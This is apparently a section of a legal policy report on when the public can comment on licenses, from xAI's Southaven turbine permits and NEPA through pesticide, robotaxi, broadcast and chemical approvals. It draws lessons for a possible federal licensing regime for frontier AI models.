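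The comments did not lead to a delay or fewer turbines, partly for a legal reason. Regulators have to approve a project that meets the pollution standards even if its neighbors oppose it, as Stribling explained in *Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven* (2026). Two hundred people saying they did not want the plant, or could not sleep because of it, gave the board no ground for refusal under those standards, though evidence that the modeling was wrong could have.

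The opponents' appeal, filed on April 9, focused on that kind of argument. According to the NAACP (2026), the state had relied on xAI's flawed modeling, which understated pollution from the plant and other nearby sources. The permit also did not require offsets, which are cuts in pollution from other plants to make up for the new emissions. The groups said the state's own rules required them because the Memphis area was failing the federal smog standard.

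Mississippi holds its trial-type hearing after the permit decision. Anyone aggrieved by the permit board's first vote may ask for a formal evidentiary hearing, after which the board makes a final decision and the losing side can go to a local chancery court, according to MDEQ's *Notice of Public Hearing* (2026). Objectors can present witnesses, but to the same board that has already voted against them. The board heard testimony on November 9 and 10 and upheld the permit for all 41 turbines, as Ireland reported in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (2026). The Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits* described this as the agency ruling "in favor of itself".

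Opponents have done better in federal court against the temporary turbines. The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters after giving 60 days' notice. The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech in April 2026 for installing turbines without permits. The NAACP estimated that the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and asked for pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. In June the Justice Department asked to take over as plaintiff and have the case dismissed, according to Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*.

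*xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that Judge Debra Brown turned down the Justice Department on October 19 and, on October 30, refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She accepted that Mississippi had "fairly notified" xAI of the state's view that the turbines were exempt, but held that this view did not bind the court. Under the federal rules that Mississippi had adopted, the plant was not a mobile source. The case has no final judgment yet.

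By then the exemption had covered many more turbines than the public knew about. According to Stanciuc's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (2026), state emails showed that xAI had installed 59 unpermitted turbines. Nguyen's *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* (2026) reported that the company agreed with the state at the end of July to remove all 69 temporary turbines then at the site.

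An AI licensing statute could easily have the same gap. If it exempted test versions or limited previews, a developer might call a model a test version or preview and give it to millions of people while the agency took comments on the official release. Congress could reduce the risk by capping the number of users and the length of any preview, and by requiring the agency to publish each exemption it grants.

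The permanent Southaven plant will also need a Title V permit, so residents should get another comment period and a chance to petition EPA. But the turbines will probably be running by then, and Mississippi is in the Fifth Circuit, where EPA does not have to reconsider a construction permit during Title V review.

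## Does environmental review under NEPA give the public a say in a license?

People can sometimes comment on a federal license even when the statute that creates the license gives them no right to. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions, including whether to license private projects. For more than 40 years, an agency preparing the most detailed kind of study had to publish a draft and take public comment on it.

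That duty came mainly from regulations, which the Trump administration repealed in 2025. The Act itself requires much less, and a law signed on December 3, 2026 restricts lawsuits over these studies. NEPA probably would not apply to most approvals of AI models.

### When an agency has to do a review

NEPA requires a detailed statement for "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". Granting a federal license for a company's project can be such an action. *Calvert Cliffs*, the 1971 decision that brought environmental issues into mandatory reactor hearings, was a NEPA case.

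The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) outlines three levels of review. Agencies handle most decisions through a categorical exclusion, a finding made in advance that a type of action normally has no significant environmental effect. An environmental assessment is a shorter study for an action that probably won't have significant effects, or whose effects are unknown. An agency that expects significant effects must prepare an environmental impact statement (EIS). According to the House Natural Resources Committee (2024), an EIS covers alternatives to the proposal and any irreversible commitments of resources, among other things.

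Some decisions need no study, including those that are not final, those that leave the agency no discretion, and those for which a study would conflict with another law, as the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* explains.

### What the Act itself gives the public

Section 102(2)(C) of NEPA requires an agency to consult other federal agencies with relevant authority or expertise before it completes an environmental impact statement. It must then make the statement available to the public, along with the views of federal, state and local environmental agencies. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) reproduces this clause in a marked-up copy of the Act. The clause does not require the agency to publish a draft, ask the public for its views or respond to them.

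Even the public's right to read the documents is limited, because the clause provides for publication under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets agencies withhold trade secrets. These might include some of an AI developer's test results.

In 2023, Congress added section 107(c) to NEPA, which requires an agency to request public comment in the notice announcing that it will prepare an EIS. People can comment on alternatives and impacts, and can send relevant studies.

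Section 107(c) of NEPA requires an agency to request public comment when it announces that it will prepare an environmental impact statement, before it has written its analysis. A commenter can suggest that the agency study a particular river or a cheaper design, but cannot yet point out mistakes in the analysis. The requirement does not apply to environmental assessments or categorical exclusions.

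### The regulations that required comment on a draft

The right to comment on a draft environmental statement came from the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House office that NEPA created to advise the president. In 1970 President Nixon ordered CEQ to issue guidelines for these statements. In 1973 CEQ proposed a revision under which agencies would circulate drafts to other agencies and make them available to the public (Council on Environmental Quality, 1973).

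President Carter went further in 1977, directing CEQ to issue regulations and ordering agencies to follow them. Under the 1978 regulations, an agency had to request comments on a draft EIS from the public, including people who might be interested or affected, and allow at least 45 days for them. It had to respond in the final statement, either by changing the analysis or by explaining why a comment did not justify a change. The agency then normally had to wait 30 days before making its decision.

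This system had a legal weakness because NEPA does not expressly give CEQ the power to bind other agencies. In November 2024, a panel of the D.C. Circuit held in *Marin Audubon Society v. FAA* that CEQ lacked that power. Neither side had raised the question, and most of the court's active judges later wrote that the panel had not needed to answer it. Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026) identifies the ruling as one of two events that led to the repeal.

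The other event was President Trump's executive order of January 20, 2025, which revoked Carter's order and gave CEQ 30 days to propose rescinding the regulations. CEQ responded on February 25 with an interim final rule, which an agency adopts before it takes comment. That rule, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (Council on Environmental Quality, 2025), set a comment deadline of March 27 and removed the regulations on April 11.

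CEQ received about 108,385 submissions, of which about 90,123 were form letters and 457 were unique comments. Some people complained that the comment period was meaningless because the repeal took effect 15 days after the period closed. CEQ replied that the law had not required it to take comment. It made the repeal final on January 8, 2026, without changes.

The number of objections was never likely to matter much, because CEQ had concluded that it lacked the authority to keep binding regulations without Carter's order. It still advises agencies, and in September 2025 it issued guidance and a template for agency procedures, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* (2026), but neither is binding.

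### Three agencies before and after the repeal

Each agency now sets most of its own comment rules. Many adopted new procedures on June 30, 2025 or soon after. The Army Corps of Engineers is the licensing agency among the three agencies below. It issues the permits companies need before they fill wetlands or other protected waters.

| Agency | Before the repeal | Under the procedures of mid-2025 |
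|---|---|---|
| Department of the Interior | Comment on the notice announcing an EIS and again on the draft | Comment on the notice, with comment on a draft left to the agency's discretion |
| Department of Energy | At least 45 days to comment on a draft EIS, and at least one public hearing | Comment on the notice, with comment on a draft left to the agency's discretion |
| Army Corps of Engineers, for individual wetlands permits | Usually 15 to 30 days to comment on the permit application, plus comment on a draft EIS if the Corps prepared one | Comment on the permit application continues, but CEQ's rule on draft statements no longer applies |

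Interior's old regulations supplemented CEQ's, and Interior cited the repeal of CEQ's regulations when it replaced its own, in a notice republished by IHMM, an institute for hazardous materials managers. Interior moved most of its procedures into a handbook, and the Department of Energy likewise put most of its procedures in a document outside its regulations. Courts generally make agencies follow their regulations but are much less willing to enforce a handbook, so the public lost some legal protection as well as the guarantee of seeing the draft.

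The Corps's comment period survived because it does not depend on NEPA. Section 404 of the Clean Water Act allows the Corps to issue permits only "after notice and opportunity for public hearings". A president can revoke an order and a White House office can repeal its regulations, but neither can remove a requirement that Congress wrote into the permitting statute.

Section 404 also allows general permits, each of which covers a category of similar work. The Corps takes public comment when it issues a general permit, but usually not on each project that uses it. The law of December 2026 extends the term of nationwide general permits from five years to 10, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), so the public will comment on them half as often. An AI agency could likewise approve a class of similar models in advance.

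The rules will change again soon. Joule Post reports that the new law gives every federal agency until June 1, 2027 to rewrite its NEPA procedures. For decades, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own regulations gave people at least 45 days to comment on a draft environmental impact statement. The law firm Womble Bond Dickinson warned in *Senate Permitting Reform Would Reshape NEPA Review* that the bill could lead to changes at the Commission too.

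### Seven County and judicial deference

An agency that ignores comments may still worry about losing a lawsuit, but the Supreme Court greatly reduced that worry in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a federal license for a railway. A group of Utah counties wanted to build about 88 miles of track so that companies could ship crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, published a draft EIS, held public meetings and received more than 1,900 comments. The final EIS was more than 3,600 pages long, and the Board approved the line in 2021.

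The D.C. Circuit threw out the approval because the Board had not looked closely enough at the extra oil drilling the railway might encourage in Utah, or at the refining of that oil on the Gulf Coast. On May 29, 2025, the Supreme Court reversed without a dissent. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for five justices that courts must give agencies "substantial deference" on what an EIS covers and how much detail it contains. The Board did not have to study drilling and refining because they were separate projects that it did not regulate. Even a flawed EIS would not necessarily justify canceling an approval, unless there was reason to think the agency might have decided differently with a better one.

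Three other justices agreed with the result for a narrower reason. Justice Sotomayor wrote that the Board had no power to reject a railway because of harm that others might do with its cargo, so it did not need to study that harm. Under this approach, the scope of a NEPA review depends heavily on what the agency's governing statute lets it consider.

*Seven County* is consistent with *Loper Bright*, which ended judicial deference to agencies on the meaning of statutes, because Kavanaugh treated the scope of an EIS mostly as a factual and practical judgment. The decision left comment periods in place but made comments less valuable, because an agency can now give a short, reasonable answer to a well-supported objection and expect a court to accept it.

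### From the SPEED Act to the law of December 2026

Congress took up the same theme in the Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development (SPEED) Act. The House passed the bill 221 to 196 on December 18, 2025, with support from 11 Democrats, according to CSAC's *Federal Update* (2025). The bill then went to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, according to ENR's *House Passes NEPA Review Overhaul* (2025).

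Senate negotiators wrote a broader bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which senators introduced on September 30, 2026. Congress passed it instead of the SPEED Act, by 62–33 in the Senate on November 19 and 249–176 in the House on December 1. *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (Geman, 2026) lists renewable energy developers, oil and gas companies and the AFL-CIO among its supporters. Many environmental advocates and several tribal groups opposed it.

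According to Joule Post, the new law makes three changes to lawsuits over environmental reviews. A challenger must sue within 150 days, down from six years. Only those who commented during the comment period can sue. And a court that finds a review inadequate can only send it back to the agency for correction, so the project's approval stays in force. The ENR and EPW Democrats' *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment* adds that the limit on who can sue does not apply where the comment period took place before the law was enacted.

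The environmental lawyer David Bookbinder opposed the bill but thought 150 days was plenty of time for anyone who had followed the review. His main objection to the new rules on these lawsuits was the limit on remedies. He argued in an October memo that an agency that can't lose a project in court has every reason to put as little effort as possible into its study. He conceded that the change was smaller than it looked, because courts had already become reluctant to cancel permits over a flawed review when the agency would probably approve the project again.

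The limit on who can sue gives people a new reason to comment, but it could also stop them from suing over errors they had no chance to raise. In the version introduced in September, a challenger could sue only over issues she had raised. If an agency takes comment only when it announces an EIS, nobody can point out an error in the analysis, because the agency has not yet done the analysis. The Clean Air Act deals with a similar problem by excusing people who could not practicably have raised an objection in time. Without a similar exception, an agency could protect its analysis from lawsuits by not publishing a draft.

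### Would approving an AI model be a major federal action?

If developers legally needed an agency's approval before releasing each frontier AI model, the agency would seem to have the "substantial Federal control and responsibility" that Congress wrote into NEPA's definition of a major federal action in 2023. It would have trouble denying this if it could refuse a model or attach conditions to its use.

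NEPA can also apply to a product that has no fixed site. In 2020 a federal judge in California found that the Food and Drug Administration had violated NEPA by approving a genetically engineered salmon without adequately studying what would happen if the fish escaped and established themselves in the wild.

The wording of the AI statute could change the answer. If the agency had to approve every model that passed a fixed set of tests, it would have no discretion and probably no NEPA duty. It would probably also have no NEPA duty if the statute barred it from considering environmental harm. In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), the Supreme Court held that an agency need not study pollution from Mexican trucks because it had no power to keep the trucks out. The AI agency might also create a categorical exclusion for model approvals, on the ground that they normally have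 no significant environmental effect.

The new law may have made this step harder for the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), which describes the bill as introduced, reports a longer list of exclusions from the definition of a major federal action. An approval that involved real judgment about a model's dangers would probably still count as one.

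### Would it affect the physical environment?

A harder obstacle comes from a dispute that followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The plant's other reactor was undamaged but stayed shut while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered whether to let it restart. A residents' group called People Against Nuclear Energy (PANE) argued that a restart would cause severe anxiety among people living nearby, and that NEPA required the agency to study that harm.

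The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). Justice Rehnquist accepted that NEPA covers effects on human health, including psychological health, but only if a change in the physical environment is a close enough cause of them. He compared this limit to the rule in injury cases that a defendant is not responsible for every remote consequence of an act. The residents' anxiety would come from knowing about the risk of an accident, and that risk was not itself a change in the physical environment.

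Under this test, NEPA would not cover many of the harms that people fear from AI. A model that spread false information, put translators out of work or helped criminals commit fraud might do great damage without changing the air, water or land. Fear of a future catastrophe would fall outside NEPA for the same reason as the fear at Three Mile Island.

The decision does not exclude physical damage from an accident. Agencies routinely study the radiation a reactor could release, including in unlikely accidents. An outsider could therefore argue that a model might help someone make and spread a pathogen, or break into the controls of a chemical plant or dam. Those events would clearly affect the physical environment, so the dispute would be about causation.

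### Would the approval cause the harm?

Two appeals courts have considered a similar question, whether NEPA requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to study the risk of a terrorist attack. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), the Ninth Circuit held that the agency could not categorically refuse to study an attack on a planned store for spent fuel in California. The agency had called an attack too remote a possibility, even though the government was spending heavily to protect nuclear sites from one. The Third Circuit disagreed in a 2009 case about the Oyster Creek reactor in New Jersey, holding that an attacker's independent act would break the causal link between renewing the plant's license and the damage from an aircraft attack.

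The Ninth Circuit's reasoning would apply fairly well to AI licensing. It would be awkward for the agency to call misuse too speculative to study when Congress had created the licensing system because it thought dangerous misuse was plausible, and the agency was testing models for it. The agency could also prevent the harm by refusing a license, whereas the Surface Transportation Board could not prevent the harm from oil drilling.

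But the law has moved toward the Third Circuit's view. A pathogen release would require a person to misuse the model, get materials, succeed in the laboratory and carry out an attack. *Seven County* gives an agency wide latitude to decide that such a sequence is too remote. Before the 2026 bill passed, *What NEPA reform could mean for habitat review* (Waters, 2026) described it as limiting an EIS to effects with a "reasonably close causal relationship" to the immediate project and excluding speculative ones.

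The argument that NEPA does not apply is therefore stronger for a general-purpose model than for one approved for a specific physical task, such as operating a dam or a chemical plant, where a malfunction could pollute a river without anyone intending it.

### Would the agency's own safety review be enough?

Even if an approval passed all these tests, the agency could argue that its safety review substituted for a NEPA review. Since the 1970s, courts have excused the Environmental Protection Agency from preparing an EIS for some decisions under environmental statutes. They reason that those statutes already require the agency to study the environment, with comparable procedures, so an EIS would duplicate its work. Courts have mostly limited this exception to agencies whose main job is environmental protection.

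An AI agency would not easily qualify on that basis, because a developer's safety case could be excellent on cyberattacks and contain nothing about rivers or wildlife. According to the Congressional Research Service, however, the bill as introduced would also let "functionally equivalent" federal reviews replace NEPA reviews. If an AI statute required the agency to consider physical harm, publish its evidence and take comment, it would be much easier to argue that the agency's review was functionally equivalent. The public would lose little, since comment under the AI statute would cover the model's dangers more directly.

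If someone did sue, the case would probably go to the D.C. Circuit, because the Democrats' summary assigns that court NEPA claims about projects "with no physical location", and an AI model fits that description. The challenger would also need an injury of her own. The introduced bill required "direct harm", according to Bookbinder, and a person who faced the same diffuse risk as everyone else would struggle to show it.

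### The power and water used by data centers

By the time a developer asks to release a model, it has already used the electricity and water needed to train the model. Approving the release cannot cause that use, so the use does not bring the approval under NEPA, even though it is a physical effect.

Running the model for millions of users would take more power, and an outsider has a better argument here because nobody could use the model without the approval. Under *Metropolitan Edison*, though, that link is not enough. The developer might run another model on the same chips if the agency refused this one. The data centers and power plants are also separate projects, regulated mostly by other agencies, like the drilling and refining in *Seven County*. A court would probably let the agency leave them out of its review.

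NEPA can apply to a data center itself if the project needs a federal decision, such as a lease of federal land or a Corps permit to fill a wetland. Neighbors might then get to comment on its turbines or cooling water. Many private data centers need no such decision. A Mississippi state board issued the permit for xAI's turbines in Southaven, and NEPA does not apply to state decisions merely because they carry out a federal pollution law. Even when NEPA covers a data center, the review would concern the site, so comments on whether the models running there could help someone build a weapon would be largely irrelevant.

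If a statute required a license before large training runs, and not just before releases, the license would be more closely tied to power and water use, because the agency would be deciding whether the developer could use them for the run at all. The agency could still argue that the data center already existed and would run at full capacity either way. That argument would be strong for an existing site but weaker for one built for that training run.

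### Analysis without a required result

NEPA would not let the public stop a dangerous model, even if approving the model clearly triggered environmental review. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), the text that negotiators proposed for the new law, describes NEPA as a procedure for informing the public and federal decision-makers, and adds that nothing in it "mandates a particular outcome".

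The Supreme Court had reached the same conclusion in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a Forest Service permit for a ski resort in Washington State. Opponents worried about a herd of mule deer that migrated through the valley. The Court held that NEPA prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". If the Forest Service had studied the matter properly, it could have decided that the benefits of skiing justified the permit, even if the entire herd would be lost.

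## Which statutes invite comment on a product rather than a site?

People who live near a reactor or a gas plant can attend a meeting in their own town, but a pesticide, a car or an AI model goes wherever its customers take it, so the people exposed to it may have nothing else in common. Congress has still opened some approvals of individual products and services to outsiders, including under the laws on pesticides, on vehicles that do not meet federal standards and on broadcasting. The law on new chemicals gives the public much less of a role.

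### New ingredients and new uses in pesticides

Companies generally cannot sell a pesticide in the United States until EPA registers it under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA). Section 3(c)(4) of FIFRA requires EPA to publish a notice of each application to register a pesticide if it "contains any new active ingredient or if it would entail a changed use pattern". The notice must allow 30 days in which "any Federal agency or any other interested person may comment". A beekeeper in Maine can therefore object to an insecticide for almond orchards in California without showing that it will reach her hives.

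The main weakness of this right is its timing. EPA has to publish the notice promptly after the application arrives, and its review of a new active ingredient typically takes about two years. Commenters learn the ingredient and its proposed uses, but EPA has not yet analyzed the risks at that point. They also don't get the company's studies, because section 3(c)(2)(A) doesn't require EPA to release those until 30 days after it registers the product.

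In 2009 EPA began to address this voluntarily. For new active ingredients, and for the first food, outdoor or residential use of an ingredient, it now normally publishes its risk assessment and proposed decision and takes comment for another 30 days. EPA's regulations also require it to answer comments on the application when it announces a registration. FIFRA itself requires neither the second comment period nor the answers.

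Courts enforce the comment period in the statute. In June 2020 the Ninth Circuit canceled EPA's approval for spraying growing soybeans and cotton with dicamba, a weedkiller that can drift onto neighboring fields. That October EPA approved the same use again without publishing the applications for comment. A federal judge in Arizona threw out the new approvals in 2024. The judge reasoned that the earlier ruling had left no valid registration for spraying growing crops, so the use counted as new and EPA should have taken comment.

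### Vehicles that do not meet the standards

Carmakers can normally sell a new model without prior approval. They certify for themselves that it meets the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterward. A company whose vehicle does not meet a standard can apply for a temporary exemption under 49 U.S.C. 30113. NHTSA must then "publish notice of the application and provide an opportunity to comment". The statute does not set the length of the comment period.

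NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) lists four possible grounds for an exemption: economic hardship, testing a new safety feature, testing a low-emission vehicle, and that the standards would keep a vehicle off the market even though it is at least as safe overall as one that complies. The last ground matters most for driverless cars. NHTSA must also find that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and the purposes of the safety law. It must publish its decision, but section 30113 does not require it to answer each comment.

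### One robotaxi, from application to decision

Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, builds an electric robotaxi with two rows of seats facing each other and no steering wheel or pedals. The company certified that the vehicle met every standard, and NHTSA opened an investigation into that claim. In August 2025 NHTSA closed the investigation by exempting Zoox's vehicles for demonstrations, on condition that the company cover or remove every statement that they complied. The exemption did not allow Zoox to charge for rides.

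Zoox needed an exemption under section 30113 to run a business, and it applied on August 22, 2025. It wanted to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years without meeting parts of eight standards. These covered equipment such as windshield wipers, mirrors and the brake pedal, which Zoox considered unnecessary in a vehicle that no human would drive.

NHTSA (2025) announced the application that September but did not ask for comment. It first wanted enough information to judge the application, and promised to seek comment later on everything Zoox had supplied. This order was sensible because, when the comment period opened on March 11, 2026, the public could read not only the application but also Zoox's answers to the agency's questions, its owner's manual and its guide for emergency crews. Zoox had claimed confidentiality for parts of its material, so the docket contained redacted versions.

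NHTSA took comments for 30 days on Zoox's application for a temporary exemption and received 120 (Federal Register, *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements*, 2026). It asked whether to grant the exemption and, if so, on what terms. The question about terms let opponents contribute usefully even if they expected NHTSA to grant the exemption.

The American Council of the Blind (2026) supported the petition, citing its work on accessible transportation. MEMA (2026), the vehicle suppliers' association, also commented.

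The Transportation Trades Department, a federation of transportation unions, opposed the exemption. Its letter, *Zoox Must Adhere to National Roadway Safety Standards* (2026), objected that NHTSA would be "governing by exemption" when it should write general standards for driverless vehicles. It also argued that passengers might be unable to get out after a crash or system failure, that Zoox had not clearly defined the conditions in which the vehicle could drive safely, and that hackers might interfere with the controls. If NHTSA granted the exemption anyway, the federation wanted Zoox to keep operational control at all times, get approval before expanding where and how the vehicles drove, and report malfunctions and remote interventions. It also wanted a ban on marketing the vehicles to public transit agencies.

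NHTSA announced on July 30, 2026 that it had granted the exemption, about 11 months after Zoox applied. This was fast by the agency's past standards. When NHTSA announced changes to the process in June 2025, it quoted an official who said critics had rightly complained that it took years. The exemption runs to July 31, 2028. *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, describes it as the first of its kind for a passenger vehicle without manual controls.

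| Subject | Condition on Zoox |
|---|---|
| Numbers | No more than 2,500 vehicles in each of two years, and no sales to the public |
| Human oversight | Trained remote assistants available at all times, all of them in the United States |
| Operation | No driving in adverse weather and no unaccompanied children under eight |
| Public information | Published maps of where the vehicles operate |
| Reports to NHTSA | Crash data and video, notice of major software and hardware releases, and monthly reports on events such as lane departures and traffic citations |
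| Enforcement | NHTSA may change, suspend or revoke the permission, and Zoox must be able to stop the whole fleet on its order |

Several conditions resemble what the unions asked for, particularly the reporting requirements and the agency's control over expansion. That is weak evidence that their letter influenced the agency, because NHTSA had announced in June 2025, before Zoox applied, that it would attach adjustable terms to such exemptions. Baker Donelson's summary of the conditions does not mention a ban on marketing to transit agencies.

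Many people's main question about a robotaxi is whether its software drives well, and objections on that point were the hardest for NHTSA to act on. In granting the exemption, NHTSA said that federal standards contain no performance requirements for automated driving systems and that it had "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" at this stage, as quoted in Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). Its main task was to compare the vehicle with a compliant one, for example by checking that it could stop in the same distance without a brake pedal. NHTSA could address the driving through the exemption's conditions, but a commenter with good evidence of bad driving could not point to a federal standard that the driving failed to meet.

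The comment period also closed before one piece of evidence emerged. In July, shortly before the grant, Zoox recalled its 105 vehicles for a software update because the vehicles might not detect heavy smoke, according to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade site. NHTSA had promised to consider late comments where possible, but it did not have to reopen the period.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

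The Zoox case was the first real test of a program that NHTSA had been revising since April 2025. That month, NHTSA began offering demonstration exemptions to vehicles built in the United States as well as imports. The exemptions for imports had covered more than 460 driverless vehicles from 2016 through 2025. Demonstration exemptions fall under a separate provision, section 30114(a), for purposes such as research and display. NHTSA usually exchanges questions with the applicant before sending a decision letter, without a public comment period.

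The June 2025 change matters more for public participation. Previously, if NHTSA set terms for an exempted vehicle, it wrote them to last the vehicle's whole life. It now issues an "operational authorization" along with the exemption and can replace that authorization as the technology develops. A company might start with slow trips in one neighborhood and later get permission for a quite different kind of operation.

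NHTSA said in its request for comment that it could change the terms later by letter and would publish the letters. It has a good reason for this, since it could not sensibly write rules in 2026 for software that Zoox will run in 2028. But the public comments only once, when the agency knows least about how the vehicles will perform. Publishing the letters lets people see that an expansion has happened, but gives them no right to comment on it beforehand.

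On July 31, 2026, NHTSA also published an interim final rule letting the agency exempt vehicles that a company built before getting an exemption. It took comment on the rule only after issuing it, and later extended the comment deadline by 30 days at the request of a carmakers' association. It separately asked for comment on new guidance for applicants.

The exemption process may not last long in its present form. The agency is rewriting many of the standards that hinder driverless designs, and NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* predicts that individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary" once the rewrite is finished. The public can comment on the new standards, but it could then no longer comment on each new vehicle. NHTSA is also funding a three-year project to develop the first performance standards for automated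 driving, so the exemptions could disappear before there is any federal standard for how well the software drives.

### Broadcast audiences and petitions to deny

Section 309 of the Communications Act gives outsiders a stronger right than comment, but they must do more to use it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) may license a broadcast station only if doing so serves the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". After announcing that it has accepted an application, it must wait at least 30 days before granting it. Under section 309(d), "any party in interest" may file a petition to deny the license. The petition must contain specific facts that, if true, would make a grant inconsistent with the public interest, and someone with personal knowledge of those facts must normally swear to them in an affidavit.

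If the FCC grants the license without a hearing, it must issue a concise statement of reasons that disposes of "all substantial issues" in the petition. It must hold a hearing if the petition raises a substantial and material question of fact, but it rarely finds that one does. People who cannot meet the requirements for a petition may send an informal objection under the FCC's regulations.

Listeners gained their place in this process through a challenge by the United Church of Christ. In the 1960s, the church and residents of Jackson, Mississippi, opposed renewing the license of WLBT, a television station they accused of discriminating against Black viewers, who made up almost half its audience. The FCC refused to treat the challengers as parties because they had no economic stake and did not operate a station that might suffer interference. It renewed the license for a year without a hearing.

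The D.C. Circuit reversed in *Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1966). Judge Warren Burger, later Chief Justice, wrote that the FCC could not rely on itself alone to represent listeners. The agency had to let some responsible representatives of the audience take part, although it could limit their number. After a hearing, the FCC renewed the license again, and in 1969 the court vacated that renewal too.

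This precedent helps with AI because the viewers had suffered no injury that set them apart from the rest of the audience. But a station has a service area, and the FCC looks at whether a petitioner lives in it or regularly tunes in. An equivalent test for a widely used AI model would admit most of the country, so an agency would probably have to choose which organizations to admit, as Burger suggested.

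### New chemicals

Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) requires a company to notify EPA at least 90 days before making a chemical that is not on the agency's national inventory. Within five working days, EPA must publish a notice that identifies the chemical and lists its intended uses. Unlike the pesticide law, section 5 does not require EPA to give people time to comment on the notice.

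EPA asks for comments anyway. It publishes lists of the notices it has received, usually monthly, and allows 30 days for comments on any of them. But the company that submitted a notice can claim the exact chemical identity as a secret, and EPA then prints a generic name that reveals only the general type of molecule. If the company also keeps its own name and the details of the use confidential, an outside toxicologist has almost no information on which to base a comment.

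Since 2016 EPA has had to decide whether each new chemical poses an unreasonable risk before manufacture can begin. If it concludes that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, it must publish a statement of its findings, but it need not publish a draft first. If it has concerns, it typically negotiates an order restricting what the company may do. It often follows the order with a rule applying similar limits to other manufacturers. It normally takes comment on that rule, but by then the original company may already be making the chemical.

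### Deciding what is new enough for comment

An agency that took comment on every small change to every product would have little time for other work, so each of these laws needs a way to select the applications that warrant comment.

| Law | What triggers public notice | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| FIFRA section 3(c)(4) | A new active ingredient or a changed use pattern | Another brand of a registered ingredient, for the same uses |
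| 49 U.S.C. 30113 | A vehicle that does not meet an existing standard | A driverless car with ordinary controls |
| Communications Act section 309 | Most new licenses, renewals and major changes, whether or not anything is novel | Minor changes to a station |
| TSCA section 5 | A chemical that is not on the inventory, or a use that EPA has named in a rule as significantly new | Some chemicals made in small quantities, under an exemption |

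The vehicle trigger works worst as a test of novelty, because it depends on standards regulators wrote decades ago. Zoox had to go through public comment because its robotaxi lacked a brake pedal. A conventional car with the same driving software could meet every standard and need no exemption. Tesla has not applied for an exemption for its Cybercab, which also has no steering wheel or pedals, and according to Axios it is now unlikely to. If Tesla certifies the car itself, there will be no public comment period. An AI law would have the same flaw if it required comment only when a model failed one of a fixed set of tests, since a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test for would not trigger comment.

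The inventory used for new chemicals is clear, because a molecule is either on it or not. The same approach would cover far too many AI models, because developers adjust their models constantly and each adjusted version is technically a different model, even if the only change is in the tone of its refusals.

FIFRA is the best starting point because it invites comment on new uses as well as new ingredients. EPA's regulations treat a use as new if, for example, it would significantly increase people's exposure to the ingredient or expose them by a different route. An AI agency could likewise take comment when a developer submitted a newly trained model, let an existing one operate computers unsupervised, or published the weights of a model previously available only through the company's servers.

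This would be difficult to carry over to AI models, because a chemist can identify an active ingredient before anyone reviews its safety, but a developer may discover a model's new abilities only during testing or after release. The agency would sometimes have to take the developer's word for whether a model was novel, much as states take the permit holder's word on minor changes to Title V air permits.

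### Publishing the evidence without the secrets

FIFRA limits secrecy the most. Section 10 protects manufacturing processes and, in most cases, the identity of inactive ingredients, but it makes the results of safety tests on registered pesticides public even if the company considers them trade secrets. TSCA similarly limits secrecy for health and safety studies. Section 30113 sets no comparable minimum for public disclosure, and in the Zoox case people had to comment on redacted documents.

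The chemical company Monsanto challenged FIFRA's disclosure rules as a taking of its property without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets could be property for this purpose. Monsanto had a valid claim over some data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed confidentiality, but not over data submitted later. By then Congress had warned companies that EPA would disclose test results, so Monsanto could decide whether a registration was worth the disclosure. An AI statute that announced its disclosure rules before developers applied would be in a similar position.

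In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that could have forced cigarette makers to publish the ingredients of each brand. Disclosing a model's dangerous-capability test results would be easier to defend than disclosing its training methods, because the results are closer to the safety studies in *Monsanto* and the methods are closer to the ingredient lists in *Philip Morris*.

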